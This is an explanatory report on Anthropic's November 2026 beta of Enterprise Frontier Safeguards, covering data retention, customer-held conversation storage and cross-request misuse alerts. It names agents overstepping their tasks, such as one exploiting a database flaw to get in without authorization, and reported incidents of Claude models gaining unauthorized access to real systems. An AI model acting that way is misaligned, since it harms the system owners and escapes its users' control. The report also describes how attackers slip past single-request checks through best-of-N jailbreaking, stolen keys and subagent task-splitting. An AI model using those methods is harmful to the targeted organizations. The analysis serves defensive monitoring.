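# What enterprise security teams see and do with Claude misuse alerts in Anthropic's November 2026 beta

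## Why Claude misuse alerts now go to the customer

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is a monitoring system for companies that use Claude, the family of AI models from the US developer Anthropic. It scans a company's conversations with Claude for signs of serious misuse, such as preparations for a cyberattack, while the conversations sit in cloud storage that the company controls. If the scan finds any, the company's own security staff investigate. Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, an article for the trade site TechRepublic. Five months earlier, Anthropic had reserved these investigations for itself, and many of its most heavily regulated customers had balked.

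An enterprise security team protects a large company's systems and data, usually under a chief information security officer (CISO). The team spends much of its day sorting alerts from laptops, servers and network equipment. It gathers them in one program, called security information and event management (SIEM) software, and analysts decide which are false alarms and which need investigation. The team also watches for insider risk, meaning dishonest employees and outsiders who have stolen an employee's login. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with access to company tools, add to this work because an agent can break into a system that nobody told it to touch. Companies wanted help extending their insider monitoring to agents, according to Anthropic's announcement of EFS, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

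Mythos-class is Anthropic's name for its most capable models, which come in two lines, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, mainly around cyberattacks and biology. Anthropic sells Fable to anyone and offers Mythos only to approved partners. For policy purposes, it also uses the term Covered Model, which its support page *Covered Models* defines as a Claude model whose capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier generations and create elevated risk in the wrong hands. So far, every Covered Model is a Fable or Mythos model.

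Zero data retention (ZDR) is an arrangement under which an AI provider does not keep a customer's prompts and responses after it has answered. It appeals to customers such as banks and law firms because a provider cannot leak data it does not have. Anthropic grants ZDR subject to its approval, may still store data to comply with the law or combat misuse, and keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check traffic for harmful content. If the classifiers flag a session, the company may hold its inputs and outputs for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. ZDR does prevent Anthropic from storing a record of all unflagged traffic, and in June 2026 the company decided that it needed such a record.

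### The 30-day rule of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring every prompt to a Mythos-class model, and every output from one, to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Its stated reason, in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, was that some attacks become visible only across many requests, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss them. Anthropic also denies wanting the data for training and says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Its case for 30 days specifically is weaker. Help Net Security pointed out in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but never showed that the period had to be 30 days.

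The rule changed nothing for most users, because Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans and from the chat product in Claude Enterprise. It affected organizations with ZDR. Some had set up ZDR in the Claude Console, the settings site for developers, some used the coding tool Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, and others reached Claude through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry.

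These customers had often negotiated ZDR into a contract. The research firm Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that using a Mythos-class model voided such an agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. A company could keep ZDR for older models. On the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service for developers, it could switch on retention for only one workspace, while on Foundry it needed a separate Azure subscription. The Claude Platform returned an error if an organization without retention sent a request to Fable 5.

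Under the June text, Anthropic's staff could open a stored conversation only if the automated systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or if the customer asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers read these conversations using tools that blocked copying and export, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted stored conversations after 30 days unless they had become part of a safety investigation or the law required the company to keep them.

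By October the company had rewritten the page as *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, with looser wording in places. The page opens with the assurance that by default no Anthropic personnel can read retained conversations. A flag for "potential harm" is now enough to prompt a review, where the June text had "potential serious harm", and the flag is only one example of what can lead to review. The exception to deletion has also widened, from conversations under a safety investigation to conversations that the automated systems have flagged. It is unknown whether practice changed too, but on a plain reading, a false alarm could now keep a confidential conversation in storage past the 30 days.

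Customers on Amazon Bedrock, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that sells access to models from several developers, received conflicting information. Anthropic's June page said that retained data would stay in their AWS environment, but AWS's launch post told them to switch on a setting that allowed Bedrock to retain their data and share it with model providers. The post added that Anthropic required human review. On 12 June, three days after launch, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, citing a US export control directive. Access stopped, and InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had already enabled sharing to restore the zero-retention default. Anthropic now lists Fable 5 as generally available again. AWS's later documentation, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, states that AWS stores and processes the retained data itself, does not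 share it with outside model providers, and uses its own staff for any human review.

### What regulated firms objected to

Anthropic says the companies it spoke to generally accepted the security argument, but many still found the models difficult to use on these terms. Part of the difficulty was that a company that lets a new vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all of its own customers, amend contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audit. That is a lot of work for a large bank to take on for one model.

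The other part was who reads a flagged conversation. Many regulated firms must follow rules about who may see certain kinds of information, and Anthropic gives three examples. The first is privileged legal material, the confidential exchanges between lawyers and clients. A firm that shows it to an outsider may put the privilege at risk. The second is non-public information, such as an unannounced merger that a bank is advising on. The third is drug-safety reports, which describe harm that patients may have suffered from a medicine. The firms already have staff with the training and clearance to read such material, which Anthropic's reviewers lack.

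Help Net Security concluded that customers had objected only to who did the review. That fits Anthropic's account that customers saw value in having a human confirm real misuse and clear false positives. But it leaves out the concern about Anthropic holding customer data, which would have remained even if nobody there ever opened a file. Most of the evidence about customers' views comes from Anthropic, which had a remedy to present at the time, but Forrester and InfoQ had raised the same concerns about retention in June, before there was a remedy.

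### The September announcement

Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September 2026. The company said it had developed the system with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, healthcare, telecoms and law, and with the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The companies it consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, meaning its failure could destabilise the wider financial system.

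The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the CISOs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, contributed to the design. Eight ARC members worked with Anthropic for months on what a systemically important bank would need before it could run the most capable models. Scott DePasquale, ARC's president and chief executive, said they had to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can see, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look."

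The answers favored the banks. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud account under its own keys, and alerts go to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Munish Kumar Sharma, the CISO of Wells Fargo, said that EFS gave the bank exactly what it had asked for. His praise is good evidence that the design suits a very large bank with a large security staff, but weaker evidence that it suits anyone else, because the companies consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers, as Help Net Security noted. According to the same article, the head of security at a regulated firm now has an alert queue to staff. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. It also pays for the analysts' hours, and Anthropic did not estimate in the announcement how many alerts a company should expect.

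The Stack reported that customers must still retain data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but now in their own cloud. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. The new controls are optional, and a company can choose its own storage, its own encryption keys and fully automated review separately. If a customer chooses its own storage but not fully automated review, Anthropic's reviewers presumably remain involved.

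EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 under ZDR until EFS arrived, and later added Fable 5.2. The offer covers only a customer's own internal business applications, though certain products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the offer at any time. The usage policy and the real-time classifiers still apply, but for these customers Anthropic has temporarily given up the window of stored traffic that it had called necessary in June.

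The bridge is temporary, and its end date depends on where a company buys Claude. Anthropic says it is available "for a limited time" but gives no end date. AWS says that on Bedrock, ZDR for EFS-eligible customers runs through 31 December 2026, after which AWS will retain all traffic for up to 30 days for automated abuse detection. The AWS notice covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 but does not mention Fable 5.2, the newest model, which Anthropic designated a Covered Model on 9 November. Bedrock customers using Fable 5.2 would do well to ask AWS which date applies.

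### Who can join the beta, and with which models

The beta made the September design available to customers on 23 November. In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, published the same day on the technology site Engadget, Bonifacic (2026) described the beta as a retreat from the June rule. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), it runs on the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. Anthropic's September plan had also named Claude Code and Claude Enterprise, which Pogorelec does not list. EFS may still cover Claude Code when developers run it through the Claude Platform, because it then follows its workspace's data settings.

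EFS is in public beta, but companies must apply for access, either by filling in a form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, or by asking their account team. Anthropic then checks eligibility, admits customers in phases, and sends eligible organizations instructions on how to start. It warns that completing the form does not guarantee access. Anthropic says the system is for organizations whose privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult to let Anthropic hold their data. Neither the announcement nor the form gives a precise test, so a mid-sized hospital or law firm can't tell from them whether it will qualify.

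Anthropic says eligible organizations can use versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 (the newest) of both Fable and Mythos under EFS. Organizations admitted to EFS still need separate approval as a partner to use Mythos. The temporary ZDR covers only the Fable models.

Anthropic now calls the older arrangement Legacy ZDR and does not offer it for any of the six models unless it expressly authorizes an exception. Under the new arrangement, EFS ZDR, Anthropic does not store the conversations, but the customer holds a full record of them for a time.

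After Claude answers a request, the prompt and response go into that record in the customer's storage. Automated monitoring, which the cloud provider runs on Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments, scans the stored conversations together for patterns of misuse. When it finds one, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team collects the Safety Case, opens the flagged transcripts in its own storage, works out what happened and reports back to Anthropic.

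## Where the conversations are stored and who can read them

Suppose an engineer at a bank asks Claude Fable 5.2 why a payments program keeps crashing. The request goes through the Claude Platform, the real-time classifiers check it, and Claude answers. Under Legacy ZDR, Anthropic would store neither the question nor the answer after that. Under EFS, a copy of both goes into a storage bucket, which is a container for files in the bank's own cloud account. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once it arrives there, according to Pogorelec, who draws on Anthropic's November article about the system.

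That promise begins with the transfer, so the provider must hold the conversation at least briefly between answering and delivering it. Anthropic doesn't say on its API retention page how long this interval is, or what happens if the delivery fails, for instance because someone at the bank has changed the bucket's permissions.

The record, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, will often hold more than an employee typed. Claude doesn't retain earlier requests, so a program built on it normally resends the whole conversation with each new one, including any files and command results an agent has collected. If the engineer's agent opened a table of customer accounts or a settings file with a password in it, that text presumably ends up in the bucket. Under EFS, the bank has to protect this record, which legacy ZDR did not create.

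It is less clear how long the bank must keep the data. In September Anthropic said the monitor analyzes "a rolling window of traffic" but did not give the window's length. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. The most likely reading is that Anthropic's 30-day rule sets the minimum and a company may keep conversations longer if its own rules require it.

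Neither the September announcement nor the API retention page covers early deletion. Later scans can't check a conversation that the bank deletes on day five, so Anthropic presumably restricts early deletion. But privacy law can require a company to erase a person's data on request, and such a company will want its contract with Anthropic to specify whether the duty to erase or the duty to retain takes priority.

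### Setting up the bucket and the keys

The customer's security team prepares the storage in Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage, depending on the deployment. It then writes the access policies, sets up audit logging and supplies an encryption key. EFS ZDR applies only once this setup has taken effect, so the team should confirm that it has before anyone sends sensitive material to a Covered Model.

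An access policy lists which people and programs may read, write or delete the files in a bucket. Outside software can open files in a private bucket only with the owner's permission, so the customer has to give the monitor read access. Audit logging records who used these permissions and when. With both in place, the bank should be able to check that only the monitor, and nothing else on the provider's side, has opened its conversations.

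The same policy also has to control what the bank's own staff can read. Many banks forbid their share traders to see what their merger advisers are working on, and the bucket may hold conversations from both groups. An administrator with access to the whole bucket could read both. Anthropic's design keeps outsiders from reading the text, but the customer has to set up the restrictions between its own staff.

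Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* gives the general pattern for encryption with a customer-managed encryption key (CMEK). An administrator creates a key in Amazon's Key Management Service (KMS), gives Anthropic access to it, and puts it to use in the Claude Platform or Claude Enterprise. Claude Platform on AWS has its own instructions. The monitor must decrypt conversations to scan them, so the key does not hide them from it, but the customer can cut the monitor off by withdrawing Anthropic's access to the key.

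It is unclear what happens to a company that withdraws its key under EFS, because the API retention page has no rule for this case. The company could plausibly lose access to the models, since the monitor could no longer read its conversations and Anthropic already refuses requests to Fable 5 from organizations whose retention settings fall short. Before relying on withdrawal in an emergency, a security team should ask Anthropic about this and whether its own analysts could still open the stored transcripts.

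Anthropic said in September that none of the EFS controls would change model behavior, API pricing or rate limits, but some of them disable features. A customer-managed key turns off structured outputs, which put Claude's answer in a fixed format for another program to read, for Covered Models. Under EFS ZDR, the Batch API, which processes large sets of requests in the background, doesn't accept new batches. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents, can't run sessions under EFS ZDR. A company that relies on any of these features will have to rebuild part of its software before turning on the controls that disable them.

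Other features still work, but the arrangement doesn't cover the data they handle. Anthropic stores documents sent through its Files API until the customer deletes them or they expire, and it can keep data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days. The newer versions of the web search and web fetch tools run code to filter their results, so they also fall outside the arrangement unless a developer switches the filtering off. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so a developer could send a confidential file to Anthropic's servers without seeing an error. The security team would have to catch this by reviewing how its developers use the API.

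The cloud provider charges the customer for storing the conversations, for each write and read, and for egress (data leaving the provider's network). Storage should be cheap. A request that fills Claude's one-million-token limit is roughly four megabytes of English text, so an agent run of 300 such requests would take up a little over a gigabyte if EFS stores every request in full. Screenshots and PDFs would add to that. Egress charges seem most likely where Anthropic runs the monitor, because the data never leaves the provider's environment on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments.

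### How the deployment routes differ

The routes differ mainly in who runs the monitoring. Pogorelec reported that the cloud provider runs it on Bedrock and on Google-managed deployments. Anthropic appears to run it on the other routes. Anthropic makes the same division for data processors, the companies that handle data on a customer's behalf. AWS and Google are the processors on those two routes, and Anthropic is the processor on the others. Google Cloud appears twice in the table because it offers Claude under both arrangements.

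Pogorelec names the two storage services but doesn't say which one each route uses, so the storage column is based on the cloud each route runs on. The last column shows how Fable and Mythos conversations are treated by default for a customer without EFS or temporary ZDR.

| Route | In the November beta | Who runs the monitoring | Customer's storage | Default without EFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Yes | Anthropic | Amazon S3 or Google Cloud Storage | Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days |
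| Claude Platform on AWS | Yes | Anthropic | Amazon S3 | Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes | AWS | Amazon S3 | AWS keeps them for up to 30 days, and its staff may review flagged ones |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic-managed) | Yes | Anthropic | Google Cloud Storage | Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google-managed) | Yes | Google | Google Cloud Storage | Google keeps them for up to 30 days, and its staff may assess flagged prompts |
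| Microsoft Foundry | Coming | Not announced | Azure Blob Storage, under the September plan | 30 days, with the setting made for each Azure subscription |

Bedrock customers also have a data retention mode, which an administrator sets for each region or project. AWS's *Data retention* says that in the strictest mode, "none", AWS writes nothing to durable storage and shares nothing with the model's developer. Fable 5 and 5.1 normally require a looser mode, "aws_review", which permits AWS staff to read conversations. Accounts that Anthropic has approved for ZDR can use these models in "none" mode.

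Some companies will have gone further and set an organization-wide rule that forbids every mode except "none". That rule is compatible with the temporary ZDR, which ends on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. It may not be compatible with EFS, because AWS's October documentation does not assign EFS to any mode. In early November, AWS still described customer-owned buckets and keys as plans. A company with such a rule should ask AWS before the end of the year whether it is compatible with EFS, because otherwise the company's requests to Fable could start to fail in January.

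EFS changes more on the Google-managed route. By default, Google logs every prompt and response for Fable and Mythos models, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Google keeps the logs in the customer's chosen region but does not encrypt them with the customer's keys. According to the same page, customers must enable sharing of this data with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, however, says that by default the retained data stays in Google's cloud. AWS's launch instructions in June contained a similar contradiction, which AWS has since resolved by ending the sharing. EFS should settle the question for customers who join, since the whole data flow then stays with Google.

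Claude Code and Claude Enterprise are not on the list of beta routes, but EFS may apply to Claude Code when it is used through a listed route. Claude Code follows the customer's cloud settings on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, and similarly follows its workspace's settings on the Claude Platform. Claude Code on a Claude Enterprise plan has a separate ZDR offering, which Anthropic must switch on for each qualified account. The chat product in Claude Enterprise isn't eligible for ZDR. Its customers can use their own encryption keys, but there is no sign yet that they can have conversations sent to their own buckets for monitoring.

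### Who can read a conversation

On the provider's side, only the automated monitoring systems can read the stored text. No employee of Anthropic or of the cloud provider can review it, and neither company uses it to train models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic therefore needs other data to train its classifiers to raise fewer false alarms.

A company can apparently switch off human review without moving its data. Anthropic's API retention page lists "EFS ZDR" and "Anthropic Human Review off" as separate conditions, and the Batch API does not accept new work under either. This fits the September plan, which also separated the two options. A firm that objects only to human review could then leave storage to Anthropic instead of running its own storage bucket.

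The same page makes exceptions for legal demands and for flagged conversations, which Anthropic may hold for up to two years. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the November promises. They appear under the heading "Retention regardless of arrangement", and the page counts EFS ZDR as one of its arrangements, so on a plain reading they also apply to EFS customers. But according to Pogorelec's account, no provider keeps a copy after the transfer.

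There are at least two ways to reconcile them. The passage mentions only ZDR and HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, so Anthropic may have written it before EFS existed and not yet revised it. Or the real-time classifiers may flag some requests before the transfer, and Anthropic would then keep its own copy of those. The second possibility would matter to a law firm, because the conversations most likely to be flagged could be the ones Anthropic keeps. The wording of the firm's contract should settle the question.

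Bedrock has one further exception, for child sexual abuse material. If its automated checks find an image that appears to be such material, AWS may store and review the image, and may report it to the authorities. AWS describes this as a general rule for Bedrock, and nothing suggests that EFS customers are exempt.

Courts and regulators can also approach the customer directly. Under Legacy ZDR, a company that kept no logs of its own had no transcripts to hand over in a lawsuit, but a company on EFS has at least several weeks of them.

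### The dispute over the name

Critics object to calling this zero data retention because someone still retains the data and a provider's software reads it. MindStudio's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention*, a blog post from a software vendor, says companies store their own data, "but Anthropic still reads it."

That description of the Claude Platform is accurate for Anthropic's software but not for its staff. On Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, it is wrong about the software too, because the cloud provider runs that software. Anthropic's classifiers already checked each request under Legacy ZDR, and Anthropic kept their results. The change is that the full text now remains stored after the request, so software can go back to it days later.

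Anthropic uses "zero" to refer to what Anthropic keeps. Its documentation defines "not stored" under EFS ZDR as not stored by Anthropic. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that, according to the company, EFS would eventually give customers the privacy protections of ZDR. Google uses "zero" in much the same way. For one of its restricted models, a version of Gemini 4 Argon for security work, Google Cloud keeps logs inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days. It considers these logs to meet ZDR standards for customers with a negotiated master agreement, because its staff have no right to review them.

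Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep the label. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its 30-day rule would be unpopular with customers "who have come to expect zero retention". The company saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI previewed its own zero-retention safety system the week after the report.

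The customers who endorsed EFS mostly talked about custody and were open about storing conversations. Stripe, the payments company, said it would be "retaining conversation logs in Stripe's AWS environment". Wells Fargo said that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic operates the detection. Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, praised EFS for letting customers keep sensitive data in their own environments under their own keys. Anthropic chose which companies to quote, but their reasoning holds up, because the arrangement addresses a bank's worry about a vendor holding its secrets.

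The name is still misleading if taken literally. It accurately describes Anthropic's storage, apart from the unresolved exception for flagged data, but the conversation itself stays in a storage bucket for weeks. Many companies have repeated the phrase in their own contracts and privacy notices, where readers may take it to mean that no record exists anywhere. A law firm that has told its clients that no record exists would have to correct that statement before switching to EFS.

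## How monitoring across many requests raises an alert

The real-time classifiers that check a conversation before it reaches the customer's bucket are Claude models. Anthropic has prompted or fine-tuned them to detect particular policy violations, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). They check one request at a time and need no stored record of the conversation, so they already covered customers with ZDR.

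Each request normally includes the whole conversation so far, so the classifiers can follow a single conversation as it develops. But they can't connect it with one that a colleague, another agent or the same person started an hour later. Anthropic keeps the classifiers' results even under ZDR, so an account that triggers them repeatedly should stand out. If every request passes, though, the only record left is that they passed.

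Some attacks are hard to detect without looking at many requests together. Anthropic's simplest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. Any one of these might be a clumsy question from a curious employee, but an employee is unlikely to send several hundred in an afternoon out of curiosity. Anthropic puts state espionage and data extortion in the same group, and in those attacks the individual requests may not look suspicious at all.

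### From stored traffic to an alert

Cross-request monitoring uses stored conversations. The monitor checks a rolling window of the most recent requests, and old requests drop out of the window as new ones arrive. It searches for patterns across the sessions and accounts in the window and creates a Safety Case when a pattern looks dangerous.

Suppose a thief copies the key that a bank's payments program uses to access Claude. For months, the key has been used only to ask about crash reports. On Tuesday the thief also uses it to have Claude explain how a login page works, on Wednesday to tidy a list of email addresses, and on Thursday to write a script that copies files. Each request is ordinary office work, but all three concern another company and are unlike the key's earlier use, so together they suggest an intruder.

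Anthropic has still not published the window's length. It could be 30 days, to match Anthropic's retention rule, or it could be shorter, because the monitor could have 30 days of data available and compare only a week at a time. Until Anthropic gives a figure, a security team that discovers an old break-in can't assume that the monitor analyzed the first and last steps together.

Anthropic has published just as little about the method. It refers to classifiers that can "zoom out across many requests", which suggests language models reading traffic in bulk, but it doesn't say how often they run or how much activity counts as a pattern. It also mentions the need to detect "abnormal behavior", which implies some notion of what is normal for a given company or key. That would be useful because a request to probe a network for weaknesses is routine from a bank's penetration testers, who attack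 its systems with permission, but alarming from a key that has only ever been used to summarize invoices.

It is also unclear whether the monitor compares one customer's traffic with another's. Anthropic argued in September that it had to correlate data "across time and accounts", but under EFS each company's record is kept in that company's own storage. If the monitor examines only one company's record at a time, a Safety Case can cover only the part of a larger campaign that involved that company's use of Claude.

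### What the monitor looks for

In September, Anthropic said the monitoring can identify attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. Pogorelec said in November that it can also identify AI agents going beyond what their users intended.

Offensive capabilities are the tools and knowledge for breaking into computers or causing disease. Honest work can look much like misuse of these capabilities. A bank's penetration testers write attack code, and a vaccine developer studies how viruses infect cells. Anthropic accepts that some of its models' abilities serve both benign and malicious purposes. Reading many requests together should help distinguish the two, because later requests may show whether a team reported a flaw to the software's maker or used it against somebody's server.

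The phrase "stolen or leaked credentials" could mean the passwords to a company's own systems or the keys it uses to reach Claude, and probably covers both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from September, says a thief can sell a stolen key, run attacks at the owner's expense, or disguise activity as the owner's. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist relied entirely on stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties and media.

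Help Net Security explains that per-request screening has trouble detecting a stolen key because each request made with it looks ordinary on its own. These thefts also support Anthropic's decision to alert the customer. The ShinyHunters affiliates took their keys from customers' systems, not Anthropic's, and the customer is best placed to find out how a key was exposed.

Deliberate misuse of Claude usually shows in the person's instructions, at least when someone reads them together. When an agent oversteps, the instructions are innocent and the harm lies in what the agent did to carry them out. Pogorelec's example is an agent that exploits a software vulnerability to get into an internal database or an outside system without authorization. An engineer might ask for a sales report, and the agent, lacking access to the sales database, might use a flaw in the database software to get in, possibly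 without the engineer knowing.

To catch this, the monitor has to examine the commands an agent ran and their results, as well as the prompt. Much of that evidence may come from one long run. If so, the monitor's main advantage is that it can read the run after it has finished, when the outcome is visible.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It was planning an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

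The published categories are only examples. The September threat report covers seven areas of harm, including influence operations, surveillance, fraud and conventional weapons, and Anthropic has not said whether the EFS monitor flags those too. A company worried about employees using Claude to forge invoices therefore can't assume it will get a Safety Case.

### The operation against roughly 50 organizations

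Pogorelec illustrates the need for EFS with a case from the same threat report. Anthropic tracks the group behind it as GTG-10007 and describes its members as Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha. Two were undergraduates at a Chinese university. The group targeted roughly fifty organizations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as several government agencies.

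"Targeted" covers more than successful break-ins, and Anthropic describes only three thefts or intrusions in any detail. The group took student data in bulk from an education-technology company, got into a retail company's production systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

The operators left much of the work to agents. A lead agent split the work of studying targets and exploiting the access the group gained among many subagents running in parallel. The operation saved target lists, stolen credentials, progress and standing instructions between sessions, so the operators could pause a campaign and resume it later. Separate workstreams searched security products for unknown flaws and developed malware, and some of the research continued while the operators were away.

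Anthropic has not published the requests, so what a check on single requests would have caught can only be inferred. Such a check had a fair chance of catching the most blatant ones. A request to write malware or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is suspicious in almost any setting, although defenders write exploits too. The saved notes might also have exposed the operation, because if a session began by loading them, one request would have contained both a list of targets and the stolen passwords.

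The subagents' requests would have been much harder to judge. One might have asked what software a public server was running, another might have sorted a file of results, and a third might have logged in to a machine with a password from its instructions. IT departments do all of these things every day. The third request would not necessarily show that another agent had stolen the password the day before. A check on any single request also could not have shown how many subagents there were, or that the same group was pursuing some fifty organizations.

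A monitor with the whole record could have linked the session where one agent found the password to the session where another agent used it. It could also have detected that dozens of small tasks fitted a single plan.

The case is good evidence that attackers now divide their work in a way that defeats single-request checks, but weaker evidence that EFS would catch them. Across the cyber operations in the report, attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, to which the 30-day rule doesn't apply, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team also investigated the operation, whereas under EFS the customer's staff would do that work. It is unknown how much of the pattern the automated systems found before the investigators took over. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, also covered the case, but it drew on Anthropic's report,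 so its coverage isn't independent confirmation.

### What Anthropic has published about accuracy

Anthropic has not published accuracy figures for the EFS monitor, such as the share of real misuse it catches or the share of Safety Cases that turn out to be false alarms. Anthropic expects some false alarms, since one reason it has a person look at flags is to clear them.

Anthropic has claimed 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, but that figure applies to the model's blocking safeguards, which act while a request is in progress, rather than to the monitor. A false positive from the safeguards blocks a legitimate request, while one from the monitor leads an analyst to spend time investigating an innocent colleague. The safeguards could improve a great deal without the monitor improving at all. The figure is also relative, so without the starting rate it doesn't show how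 often the safeguards are wrong.

The threat report also can't show how many operations Anthropic missed, because it presents only the most notable ones that Anthropic disrupted over about eight months.

Companies in the beta will therefore have to measure the monitor's accuracy themselves. A team can count false alarms by recording the outcome of every Safety Case from the first day. Missed attacks are harder to count, because a company knows only about the misuse that somebody has found. It could stage a mock attack and see whether a case appears, but it would need Anthropic's agreement first, because the exercise might look like a real violation of the usage policy.

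### Whether an alert blocks anything

Everything published so far indicates that a Safety Case notifies the customer without blocking anything. Anthropic said in September that once a customer receives a flag, its people "take it from there". This fits Anthropic's promise to leave model behavior and rate limits unchanged. Neither that announcement nor Abdullahi's article on the November beta mentions a blocked request or a suspended key.

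In documentation from before the beta, AWS calls its monitoring of Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock "automated offline abuse detection". "Offline" means the check runs on stored traffic, after Claude has answered. Bedrock's check for child sexual abuse material, by contrast, can block a request and return an error.

An agent that has triggered a Safety Case can therefore presumably carry on, and a stolen key will still work, until someone at the company steps in. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers took only about three hours to go from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud environment. Anthropic has not said how long the monitor takes to raise a case. If it takes a day, the alert would come too late to prevent a break-in like that one, though it would still help the company investigate and clean up.

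Other controls, such as the real-time classifiers, can still stop traffic. Anthropic says its enforcement systems apply to all traffic from customers on the temporary ZDR arrangement, and nothing suggests that EFS customers are exempt. AWS may suspend a customer's access to a model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer breaks AWS's terms or doesn't answer its questions.

A company that wants a Safety Case to shut off a key automatically would probably have to build that link itself. Doing so before anyone knows the false alarm rate would be risky, because one mistaken alert could take a payments program offline.

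## What a Safety Case contains and how it reaches the security team

Once the monitor connects the thief's three requests, the bank gets a Safety Case. Pogorelec reports that it contains no prompts or responses, so it won't include the question about the login page, the email addresses or the script. Someone at the bank has to open the transcripts in the bank's own bucket to read those.

A Safety Case in EFS is closer to a detective's case file, which exists because something may have gone wrong. The name may confuse anyone who knows AI safety research, where a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker describes listing nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm and trying to rule out each one. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry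 similarly call for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety".

### The fields an analyst would need

Neither Pogorelec's article nor Anthropic's API retention page lists the fields of a Safety Case, so a security team should look for the format in Anthropic's set-up instructions. Meanwhile, the team can work out which fields it needs and where else it could find the information if a Safety Case omits it. The table lists fields a team might want, and neither source mentions any of them.

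| Field | What an analyst would use it for | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Telling cases apart, and naming one in the report to Anthropic | The file name in the bucket |
| Accounts or keys | Finding the owner and disabling a stolen key | The company's own logs of its Claude traffic |
| Time span | Comparing the case with logins and other alerts from the same hours | The dates on the stored transcripts |
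| Category | Sending a stolen key to one team and a misbehaving agent to another | The transcripts |
| Severity | Deciding which case to open first | Nowhere, so the team would need its own ranking |
| Explanation | Checking whether the monitor had good grounds for the flag | The transcripts, if the analyst can spot the pattern |
| Status | Seeing whether a colleague already has the case | The company's ticketing system |

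The explanation is probably the most valuable of these. Without it, an analyst who opens the bank's three transcripts would see three ordinary office tasks and might well close the case.

But it is hard to explain a flag without giving away content. "The user studied another company's login page and wrote a script to copy files" reveals roughly what the thief asked for without quoting it. If the user were a banker working on an unannounced merger, a similar summary could name the target. A rule against including prompts and responses doesn't necessarily exclude summaries, so a bank should check whether its cases contain them before circulating the alerts.

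Anthropic's API retention page warns, in its guidance on health data, that protected health information can also appear in file names and other metadata attached to a message. A Safety Case that listed the names of attached files could therefore identify a patient or a law firm's client.

Even if a case includes a key, the key may not identify a person. Companies often run a whole program on one key, and the payments program might have several hundred users. The bank would need its own logs to find the right user. It could also give each team and each agent a separate key, ideally before the first alert arrives.

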